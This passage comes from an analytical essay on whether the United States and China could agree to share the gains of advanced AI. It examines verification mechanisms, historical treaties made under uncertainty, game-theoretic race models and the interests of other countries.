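| Length of the secret project | Chance of discovery in time | Deters with logarithm? | Deters with square root? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 71% | Yes | Yes |
| 12 months | 46% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 months | 26% | Yes | No |
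| 1 month | 5% | No | No |

Inspectors in the table always have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the project each month. Deterrence fails because AI shortens the project, which gives them less time to find it. To deter a government with square-root utility from a one-month project, they would need a 30 per cent chance of discovery each month.

A country could also hide chips by claiming that it had lost them in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the authorities could refuse to renew the operating licences of missing chips. If inspectors found a secret data centre, the violator could offer more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. Its rival would still not know whether there were others, and might race in case there were.

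### What exists in 2026

In February 2026, Patell and Guest wrote that the technology for verifying claims about AI was relatively undeveloped and that rule-enforcing chips might take several years. The two countries could build on existing technology, but the mechanisms that would most constrain a winner are the furthest from being ready.

| Mechanism | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
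| Matched growth | Satellites, on-site inspections, ways to count chips and weapons | A reliable measure of AI capability |
| Mutual vulnerability | The means to attack data centres | Agreed limits and a shared off-switch |
| Chips held abroad | Data centres that owners can use remotely | A host that both sides trust and that can resist pressure |
| Rule-enforcing chips | Commercial security chips and open designs | A tamper-resistant design that both governments trust |
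| Self-binding AI | Written rules for models and imperfect training methods | Reliable obedience to the rules and a way to prove it |
| AI-run joint enforcer | Only a concept | Trustworthy AI, and protection against capture |
| Merged functions | The European example | The willingness of two rivals to depend on each other |
| Short agreements | Treaties with review dates | A way to enforce them after power has shifted |

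### Signing before the means are tested

The parties gain most from insurance while the odds are uncertain, but the uncertainty may be gone by the time anyone has tested these mechanisms. Moorhouse recognizes this difficulty and is unsure whether such an agreement is possible, though he is "more hopeful than not". He points out that an agreement doesn't have to be guaranteed to work and that the parties could combine several mechanisms. But he fears that the most promising mechanisms might seem too strange to the officials who would have to approve them.

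Whether an unreliable agreement is worth signing depends on what happens if it collapses. If a collapse put both countries back where they started, with even odds, they would lose nothing by signing. But a country that had kept the rules while its rival cheated might be worse off than if it had never signed. If its chance of winning would fall from 50 to 25 per cent, a country with logarithmic utility should sign an agreement for an equal split only if the agreement has at least a 37 per cent chance of lasting. With square-root utility, that chance must be at least 55 per cent, and with linear utility the country should not sign at all.

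An early agreement should therefore avoid weakening either side before the enforcement works. The two governments could settle the shares first and keep their own deterrents, chips and research programmes while they tested inspections on something less important. They could give up independent capabilities later, and only as fast as the inspections were shown to work.

That order would be riskier for the country that was behind. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer promising not to threaten its rivals' security, because that would let it keep advancing. They think a lagging state may do better to demand a real balance of power while it still has the military and economic strength to insist on one. If China accepted American promises and waited for better technology to enforce them, the United States might no longer need its consent by the time the technology arrived. Patell and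 Guest suggest that a commitment may not have to last forever if the weaker country expects to catch up. But it would have to last until the weaker country did, which would take longer the faster the leader was pulling away.

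## What happened to earlier agreements made under uncertainty?

Governments have often signed agreements before they knew who would gain most from them, and several times one signatory later became strong enough to abandon the agreement. These cases provide evidence on whether uncertainty helps governments agree and whether they keep their promises once the uncertainty is gone. They do not test the proposal directly, because there seems to be no case of two rival states agreeing to share power that either might soon have held alone.

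In *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), the political scientist Oran Young argued that uncertainty helps governments agree. Negotiators who cannot tell how a rule will affect their own country have little reason to fight for a biased one, so they look for terms they could tolerate in any position. Young took this idea of a "veil of uncertainty" from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who thought that the effects of a rule were harder to predict if it was general and meant to last. Fearon's point that governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer can also be true, since a long agreement raises the stakes but makes it harder to know which terms to fight for. Young's argument explains how governments settle on terms, but not why they would keep them once they know how the terms affect them.

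### The Quebec Agreement

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in developing the atomic bomb. As Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, a British committee explained in July how to build a uranium bomb, and by September Britain had become the first state to decide to acquire one. President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned Churchill that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could "dictate terms to the rest of the world", and said he did not want to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour.

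Within a year the United States had overtaken Britain. The American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called the British research "a dwindling asset". The Americans hesitated to let British scientists into their project. Each side was reluctant to cooperate while it was ahead, as Moorhouse would predict.

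Roosevelt and Churchill finally agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb in August 1943. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised never to use it against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with others without each other's consent. Their scientists would exchange research freely, but two other terms already reflected Britain's weakness. Britain would most need to copy the design and operation of large plants later, yet information about these would be exchanged only as far as a joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian thought it would speed up the bomb. Churchill also gave up any interest in the industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair.

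The two countries largely kept these promises during the war, and Britain consented in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both decided to end it, but Brown writes that Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the agreement. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a new memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* describes the quarrel that followed. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to help with its plants. Truman replied that he had understood the memorandum's phrase to cover only basic science.

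In August 1946, Congress overrode the Quebec Agreement with the McMahon Act, formally the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The law banned exchanges of information about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. People who passed on secret data to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The law made exceptions only for treaties approved by the Senate and agreements that Congress approved later. The Quebec Agreement was neither, and according to the International Churchill Society (2013), Congress did not learn of it until 1947.

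Britain still had some uranium to bargain with. Under a July 1946 arrangement, the two countries split new ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened negotiations in late 1947, partly to get that ore. Arneson reports that under the January 1948 settlement, the United States consistently received most of the available uranium. Britain lost its right to be consulted before the bomb was used and got exchanges of information in nine areas, which the Americans interpreted more narrowly than Britain wanted. Holding something the leader needed had helped Britain reopen negotiations, but it gave up most of its uranium for another promise that American law could limit.

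In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own atomic bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, said Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a fully successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and Britain and the United States restored full nuclear cooperation in 1958. Brown gives much of the credit to the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, who approached President Eisenhower when the Sputnik satellites had made Americans feel vulnerable. By then Britain had its own weapons, and the United States wanted help against the Soviet Union.

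The case is discouraging because Britain and the United States were close allies. Rivals might do better in one respect, since they would be less likely to rely on a secret paper and a friendly president. But Britain could wait twelve years for cooperation to resume because the United States was not trying to dominate it and did not stop it from building a bomb. A country that lost access to AI during an intelligence explosion might be able to wait only months.

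### The Antarctic Treaty

In the 1950s nobody knew what lay under the Antarctic ice. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States had made no formal claim but was in the strongest position. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, a chapter of a 1989 American government study, estimates that the United States had a basis for claiming 80 per cent of the continent.

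The United States nearly made a territorial claim in Antarctica. A draft policy that Boggs circulated in *Antarctica* (1957) set 1 January 1959 as the tentative date for the claim. It described the continent as having "little or no present economic value" but possibly other values that nobody could yet determine. One aim was to keep Antarctica under friendly control and exclude the Soviet Union, which had already built scientific stations on land that Australia claimed.

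Twelve countries, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases and weapons tests, and its leading members may inspect any station at any time. Under Article IV, no country gives up its territorial claim or has to recognize another's, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force, such as building stations, can strengthen its claim. This removed much of the reason to race for territory without settling who owned it.

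The treaty contains no rule about minerals. According to the 1989 study, there was no pressing need for one, and the negotiators knew that a broader agreement would be harder to reach. The gap became more important as companies began to ask about prospecting. In the 1970s, Rush told President Nixon in *U.S. Policy on Antarctic Mineral Resources* that the treaty clearly permitted mining and that Antarctica almost certainly contained minerals, though nobody knew in what quantities. In 1981 the leading members decided to negotiate mining rules, partly because they thought they were much more likely to agree before any major discovery than after one. Their reasoning was much the same as Moorhouse's.

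Negotiating early did not save the Antarctic mining convention. Governments adopted it in 1988, but it needed the support of every country with a territorial claim, and in May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign. Australia and France called for a mining ban instead. Governments took less than a year to negotiate the 1991 replacement, which bans mining indefinitely and is described in the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. Lifting the ban before 2048 would need the consent of every leading member, and after 2048 any country that was a leading member in 1991 could still block a change.

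Vetoes protect the weaker members of the Antarctic Treaty system but make it hard to adapt. In May 2026 China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins, although an overwhelming majority supported it, as Jiji Press reported in *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*.

The freeze on Antarctic territorial claims has lasted for more than sixty years, but the signatories have given up little to keep it. Mining there would be extremely expensive, and no country has been able to seize the continent without provoking the others. Some members may be waiting for conditions to change. Russia, China and Belarus have spoken publicly of a future interest in Antarctic resources, according to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25*. The winner of an AI race would be much more tempted to break its agreement, because what it had promised to share would already be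 valuable and within its reach.

### The Outer Space Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, two and a half years before the first astronauts landed on the Moon. Each had landed a robotic probe there in 1966, and neither could be sure whose astronauts would arrive first. The treaty bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by declaring sovereignty or by occupying it, and bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The Americans got there first, in July 1969, and landed five more crews by 1972 without claiming any territory. Congress passed a law stating that the flags the astronauts planted were a symbol of national pride and not a claim to the Moon.

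The clearest case of a winner keeping a promise it made before the race was over is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, in which the United States agreed not to claim territory on the Moon. But lunar territory was of no practical use to the United States, and a claim would have damaged its reputation and invited Soviet claims elsewhere. The treaty also lets any country leave on a year's notice.

The Outer Space Treaty is less clear about resources. In 2015 Congress gave American citizens and companies the right to own what they extract in space, on the theory that owning a mined rock is different from owning the ground it came from. Some other governments disagree. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but fewer than 20 countries have joined it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

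Governments reached early agreements on Antarctica and space by leaving out the question of who would get the resources. A power-sharing agreement would have to settle that question. If the United States and China wanted to divide territory in the solar system, they would also have to change or leave the Outer Space Treaty.

### The seabed rules

Negotiators tried to share out the resources of the deep seabed. From the 1960s many people expected great wealth from manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 set up an international authority to manage mining outside national waters, with its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company that wanted a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines. The authority would reserve one half for the Enterprise or developing countries and let the company mine the other.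 This was a version of the rule that one side divides and the other chooses. Companies also had to accept limits on production and make their technology available to the Enterprise.

Nobody knew when seabed mining would become profitable or how much it would be worth, but the likely winners were already known because only some countries had the technology. Those countries objected to the mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, and most other industrial countries delayed ratification. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force, but almost all of them were developing countries that could not do the mining themselves or pay for the Enterprise, the international mining company the convention set up.

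In July 1994, a few months before the convention took effect, governments adopted a second agreement that rewrote the mining rules. It removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, required the Enterprise to begin mining through joint ventures, and let groups of industrial countries block important decisions. Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters.

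By 1994 metal prices had fallen and commercial mining had not begun, so the developing countries gave up only income they had hoped for. They had little to threaten the industrial countries with. China's position in AI is much stronger than theirs was, because it has its own chips, models and nuclear weapons. Its position would be more like theirs if China fell so far behind that the United States did not need its consent.

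### Agreements between armed rivals

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the United Nations. An international agency would take over all dangerous activities, such as uranium mining and the separation of bomb material, and once it was working the United States would scrap its arsenal. The Soviet Union, which would have had to accept inspection and give up its own programme first, proposed instead that the United States destroy its bombs before inspections were in place. Neither accepted the other's order, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Stalin could refuse partly because he expected to catch up. A government that saw no chance of catching up in AI would be in a weaker position to refuse, but it would have the same reason to worry about disarming first.

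The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for a fixed ratio of strength. It limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller allowances for France and Italy. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic cables and learned that it would settle for 60. In return for the lower ratio, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen many of their bases in the western Pacific, which made Japan harder to attack.

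The battleship limits lasted about fourteen years, though countries competed in cruisers instead until a further treaty limited those in 1930. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so no country could win a war by cheating for a few months. An earlier Japanese government had accepted a lower ratio, which arguably improved Japan's security, but many naval officers resented it. As they and their allies gained influence at home, the government demanded equality, and in December 1934 it gave two years' notice that it would leave the treaty.

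SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, had a similar gap. It froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides then added thousands of warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same year, allowed each side only very small missile defences and lasted thirty years. The Soviet Union broke it by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States discovered the radar by satellite in 1983 and protested, but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

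President Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. The Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia was much weaker, and Bush wanted defences against states such as North Korea. Russia responded by abandoning START II, another arms treaty. Russia's security did not collapse, because it still had far more missiles than the planned American defences could stop. An AI power that relied on a treaty to keep its rival from disarming it would similarly need enough strength to protect itself if the treaty ended.

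Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in exchange for civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. *The IAEA Solution* points out that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. It argues that the offer of civilian nuclear help played an important part in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons, but acknowledges that American protection of its allies also mattered and that civilian help may have spread weapons technology. The weaker countries have kept their side of the bargain better than the nuclear powers, which still have their arsenals.

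Ukraine's case is also a warning about territorial guarantees. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Ukraine had never fully controlled the weapons and might not have been able to keep them. But the promise did not stop Russia, the one signatory with a reason to break it, from seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022.

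### Power-sharing after civil wars

Civil wars provide many more cases. Their settlements often guarantee former enemies seats in government, posts in the army, control over a region or part of the state's income. Each side accepts an agreed share instead of fighting for everything, and the rebels usually have to disarm before they can be sure the government will keep its word.

Barbara Walter studied 41 civil wars in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997). She found that negotiation ended 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20 per cent of civil wars. She attributed the difference to the commitment problem, since two states can withdraw and keep their armies, while the sides in a civil war have to live under one government. Talks in her sample succeeded when an outside power guaranteed the sides' safety and usually failed when none did. In *Committing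 to Peace* (2002), she found that promises to share power also helped.

Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie's *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003) covers 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. The more kinds of power a settlement divided (political, military, territorial and economic), the more likely peace was to last. With only 38 cases, one more failed settlement would change the failure rate by 2.6 percentage points. Nearly all the settlements included some power-sharing, so the study mainly compares settlements that had more of it with those that had less.

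Later research was more mixed. Bumba Mukherjee (2006) found that political power-sharing tended to preserve peace when one side had won decisively, but made renewed war more likely after a stalemate. This counts against early agreement, though a victor who offers rebels a few ministries gives up much less than half of the future. Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson (2008) examined whether the parties to 83 peace agreements had kept their promises, and found that peace was more likely to last where they had actually shared military or territorial power. Sharing political posts made no clear difference, perhaps because a government gives up little when it appoints a few rebel ministers.

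None of these studies could assign power-sharing to wars at random. Suppose there are 50 easy cases, in which peace lasts 80 per cent of the time with or without power-sharing, and 50 hard ones, in which it lasts 40 per cent of the time either way. If the parties choose power-sharing in 40 of the easy cases and 10 of the hard ones, peace will last in 72 per cent of the cases with power-sharing and 48 per cent of those without, so power-sharing will look very effective even though it has no effect.

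The bias can also make power-sharing look worse than it is, because governments have most reason to share power with the groups they fear most. If the parties in the same example chose power-sharing in 10 easy cases and 40 hard ones, power-sharing would appear to do great harm. In *Who Inherits the State?* (2016), Julian Wucherpfennig and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using differences between British and French colonial rule that affected which ethnic groups held power after independence. They concluded that ordinary comparisons had underestimated how much including a group in government reduces conflict. This suggests that easy cases don't fully explain the apparent benefits of power-sharing, though the study measures ethnic groups' access to government, not the terms of peace agreements.

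Walter's finding about outside guarantors is the hardest to apply to AI. Peacekeepers or a great power can protect a disarmed rebel group from its own government, but no outside power could protect China or the United States from a rival able to dominate the world. But the two countries would not have to disarm and merge into one state, as rebels and governments usually do, so they could keep protecting themselves as long as neither had a decisive lead.

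### What carries over to AI

| Agreement | What was uncertain | What the parties promised | Who gained the advantage | Did the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval ratios, 1922 | The future balance in the Pacific | Limits on battleships | Japan, in its own region | Until Japan left in 1936 |
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Whether the bomb would work | Joint work and consent to use | United States | Only during the war |
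| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | What the continent contained | No new claims | Nobody so far | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Who would land first | No claims to territory | United States | Yes, with disputes over mining |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | How many states would build bombs | Restraint, civilian help and disarmament talks | The existing nuclear powers | Mostly on restraint, not on disarmament |
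| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Whether missile defence could work | Very small defences | United States | Until the US left in 2002 |
| Seabed rules, 1982 | When mining would pay | A share for developing countries | Industrial countries, already ahead | No, governments rewrote them in 1994 |

None of these governments gave up a prize as large as the one in an AI race merely because it had promised to, so supporters of an AI agreement cannot point to a precedent for this most important step. The promises that lasted best either required little sacrifice or were ones the other side could still enforce by imposing serious consequences. Fearon and Powell would predict this pattern, but the cases are too few and too different to show that a promise requiring greater sacrifice would fail.

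Most of the governments that escaped their obligations did so openly and legally. The United States passed the McMahon Act, Japan and later the United States gave formal notice, and the industrial countries negotiated new seabed rules. Inspectors would have found no violations in these cases. Approval by Congress might have kept the Quebec Agreement from being forgotten, but the Senate had approved the ABM Treaty, and a president ended it anyway. An AI agreement would therefore need rules about leaving as well as cheating.

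The rules for withdrawing from an AI agreement would have to match the speed of the technology. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, six months' notice was ample warning for Russia because missile defences take many years to build. If AI capability were doubling every month, a government that gave six months' notice could have systems 64 times as capable by the time the agreement no longer bound it.

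## Would an agreement make the world safer and fairer?

An agreement could benefit both governments without making the world safer or fairer. They might keep building AI as carelessly as before, or gain security at the expense of other countries and their own citizens. The effect on safety depends mainly on whether a government with a guaranteed share still feels it must finish first. Figures below without a named source are original calculations.

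### Why a shared prize makes a race less careless

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* credits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) with the first formal model of how competition erodes AI safety. In the model, each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, and more precaution makes it slower. The fastest team wins, and its level of precaution is the probability that its AI is safe. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely.

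Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap g and takes precautions s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own precautions to just under s − g, and victory would then be worth about s − g to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, where e is its enmity. It will stay behind as long as:

(1 − e)s ≥ s − g, which simplifies to s ≤ g ÷ e

The leader can therefore be as careful as the gap divided by enmity (g ÷ e) allows, which is the same rule as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' most decisive races. With a gap of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent if enmity is 1, 60 per cent if it is 0.5, and zero if it is 0.2 or less. Lower enmity helps because a follower that cares less about losing is less tempted to cut corners, so the leader can slow down.

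A guaranteed share reduces enmity by making defeat less bad. The next table applies the formula to Forethought's example with a gap of 0.2, counting a disaster as no worse than being left with 1 unit. The percentages are useful only for comparison, because the model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster.

| Terms | Chance of disaster with logarithm | With square root | With linear utility |
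|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Loser gets 10% | 17% | 70% | 78% |
| Equal split | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The improvement also depends on trust. With logarithmic utility, if both governments thought an equal split had only a 50 per cent chance of lasting, the chance of disaster would be 62 per cent instead of zero.

### Can fear of disaster restrain a government?

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that a race would then be so dangerous that both governments should prefer mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

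In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent, so the hopeful result depends heavily on how much worse a race would be than mutual restraint.

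They also describe a case in which a government would race. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead.

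A Chinese promise to respect American autonomy could change that decision. Suppose a Chinese system would also carry a 10 per cent risk of loss of control. If China were certain to keep its promise, the danger from waiting would fall from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. The United States would do better to wait if China were at least 56 per cent likely to keep its promise.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is bleaker because it starts with the race already under way. Two risk-neutral countries decide whether to deploy AGI first. A misaligned system would do each of them the same damage, D, whoever deployed it. If V is the value of a safe system, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of building it and S the loser's share, their payoffs are:

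- Country that deploys first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Country that waits: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. A country wants to be first whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however terrible the disaster might be. In his paper, David Tan calls the cases where both countries want to go first even though the winner expects a loss the "suicide region".

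Suppose that building the system costs 1, a disaster would cost each country 20, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, deploying is worthwhile in itself only when a safe system is worth more than 6.25, but each country will rush to be first once it is worth more than 1.25. Sharing the prize raises the second figure:

| Loser's share | Value above which countries rush to deploy |
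|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 |
| 10% | 1.56 |
| 40% | 6.25 |
| 44% | 11.25 |
| 50% | They never rush |

A share of about 44 per cent closes the suicide region in this example. Tan's general formula for the necessary share is:

S = (1 − π)D ÷ (I + 2(1 − π)D)

The result approaches one half as the disaster gets worse, so a 10 per cent floor for the loser would do little to slow a race between risk-neutral governments, though it provides good insurance for a risk-averse one.

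Even an equal split might fail if each government considers its own engineers more careful. Suppose each thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Each then expects that going first would cut the chance of disaster from 30 to 20 per cent. If it would lose 20 units in a disaster, that reduction is worth 2 units to it, and it gives up only 1 by going first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. An agreement would have to include safety tests that both sides trust, or each might race believing that it was protecting everyone.

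The size of the disaster does matter in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, because a country in that model can make the world safer by holding back. It can either race and accept a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to take full precautions and still have some chance of winning. In Tan's model, by contrast, a country that waits only lets its rival deploy an equally dangerous system.

Let C be the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory. W is the winner's advantage, which has the same meaning as enmity in the 2016 model. If its rival pauses, a country will pause too when:

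C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.72), σ measures uncertainty about the technology, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. For the paper's low-uncertainty case (σ = 0.1), the next table shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a country to join a pause.

| Winner's advantage | Country with a 50% chance of winning | Country with a 12% chance of winning |
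|---|---|---|
| 1 (loser gets nothing) | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 | Any harm is enough | Any harm is enough |

Halving the winner's advantage makes a pause much easier to sustain, especially for the country that is behind. But a government might still race if it expected its rival to. With equal chances and a winner's advantage of 0.5, a government would pause alone only if a catastrophe were nearly four times as bad as a victory was good. The paper is a preprint that reviewers have not yet checked, and its model allows each country only one decision.

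All these models suggest that a guaranteed share would make a race safer. The size needed differs between them, largely because of different assumptions about whether governments are risk-averse and whether one country can reduce the danger by holding back. None of the models shows how to make the winner hand over the share.

### What happened in strategy games

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually split into four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and how to spend its research effort, and could keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice.

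In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players seemed to feel justified because the leader's victory would have threatened their state's survival. When only one advanced system dominated, the facilitators came to see an agreement on the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments as "critical to success". They wrote that, although they were committed to Western values, they had become more accepting of a Chinese victory if such an agreement protected Western states.

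In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly, however, at least one team with significant research capacity usually broke the agreement secretly. Players often got better results by pausing before AGI. But no team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

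These games are weak evidence. The facilitators designed the game, decided the results of many actions and then reported their own impressions. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most games took place in Britain or the United States, and many players worked on AI or were training to, so they may have portrayed Chinese leaders wrongly. There was also no controlled comparison between games with a guarantee of autonomy and games without one. The games can help show how a guarantee could matter, but not how much it would reduce the risk of war.

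Gruetzemacher and colleagues also explain why such a guarantee would be hard to write. If China won, it might have to let Western states build their own advanced AI, because Chinese systems would probably follow Chinese rules on censorship and surveillance. To make that promise credible, the two sides would have to cooperate on some of their most sensitive technology.

### How an agreement could increase the danger

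Sharing technology can bring the follower closer to the leader, which makes the race more intense. In the 2016 model, an agreement that halved both the gap between them and their enmity would not change the level of precaution. If it narrowed the gap by more than it reduced enmity, the leader would become less careful.

The moratorium model shows a similar danger. Suppose that a catastrophe is 1.5 times as bad as a victory is good, and that the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides paused. If the winner takes everything, the leader will pause while the follower races, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent. If the leader shares enough technology to make the two sides equal, both will race and the chance rises to 15 per cent. If the agreement also halved the winner's advantage, a mutual pause would become stable. Promises about how to divide the gains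 should therefore come before large transfers of technology.

An agreement might also give governments new reasons to build systems that nobody can control. A share of the wealth from superintelligence is worth nothing unless someone builds it, so ministries and companies expecting a share might push for its development. A treaty that settled who would own superintelligence could make building it look like an agreed goal. It could also weaken opposition to reckless projects, because a government that is protected if it loses the race has less reason to object to a rival's project or sabotage it.

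One reply is that the two powers should first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement that people can control it. This would address the danger directly, and governments would not have to predict who would win or what the prize would be worth. Evidence about who was ahead would also emerge more slowly, so less of the benefit of insuring against losing would disappear while the powers negotiated their shares.

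But a pause leaves open what happens when it ends. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that inspections can calm a race while both countries are far from AGI. Once one is close, the other may deploy an unsafe system in desperation, because inspections don't make losing any less bad. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

The two governments could sign a single treaty that bans superintelligence until it passes safety tests they both accept, and that fixes each side's share of whatever comes afterwards. If bargaining over the shares threatened to delay the ban, they should sign the ban first, because even a temporary ban would reduce the danger while it lasted, and an agreement on shares would be worthless after a catastrophe.

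### Why outsiders might welcome it

Even someone who favours neither country can have reasons to want control of the future divided. Forethought's paper argues that if one autocrat controlled everything, he could impose his own narrow values and nobody could leave. With even two different systems, people could compare them and each side could learn from the other's mistakes. Someone unsure which values are right should also be wary of staking the whole future on one set.

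Parties with different values could also trade. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Ava and Ben each have 50 units whatever happens. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that resources will turn out to do 100 times as much good as usual. Ben values resources the same either way, so he promises her all his units if that happens, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. His average holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, while the good that Ava expects to do almost doubles, from 545 to about 1,040.

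Ava can do little more than double her expected good, because she can buy only what Ben owns. Moorhouse points out that the same limit applies to trade between two powers of similar size. A world with many independent groups would offer more opportunities to trade, so this argument supports dividing power among more than two governments.

He also compares early agreements with choices behind a veil of ignorance. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people who maximize their expected utility behind the veil would choose the rules that produce the greatest total or average welfare. Rawls argued in 1971 that people behind the veil would instead choose rules that protect whoever ends up worst off.

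Harsanyi's and Rawls's approaches can recommend different agreements. Suppose one agreement gives the winner 7,000 units and the loser 3,000, while another gives each side 4,000 because strict equality wastes some resources. With logarithmic utility, the first agreement gives the same average welfare as a guaranteed 4,583 units, so Harsanyi's approach favours it over a guaranteed 4,000. Rawls's approach favours the second because the worse-off side gets 4,000 instead of 3,000.

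The United States and China are only partly behind a veil of ignorance, but Moorhouse expects terms agreed under uncertainty to reflect mutual benefit more than terms agreed once one side can threaten the other. A bigger problem is that most countries already know they will not win. Someone who could turn out to be anyone on Earth would have only about a one-in-five chance of living in the United States or China, so they would be very unlikely to choose rules that gave those two countries everything.

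### Dividing what belongs to everyone

The two governments would be dividing resources that neither owns, such as the Sun's energy. The Outer Space Treaty also bars both from claiming territory in space. Everyone would bear the risks of building advanced AI, but an agreement between two governments would account only for their own losses.

Moorhouse defends early deals in general on the grounds that they benefit the parties and harm nobody else. That may be true if one country would otherwise take everything, since the rest of the world would get nothing either way. It is less likely to be true if neither party would dominate. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that neither would, and that other countries would then own half of 10,000 units. If an agreement gave everything to the United States and China in all circumstances, the other countries would lose 2,000 units on average.

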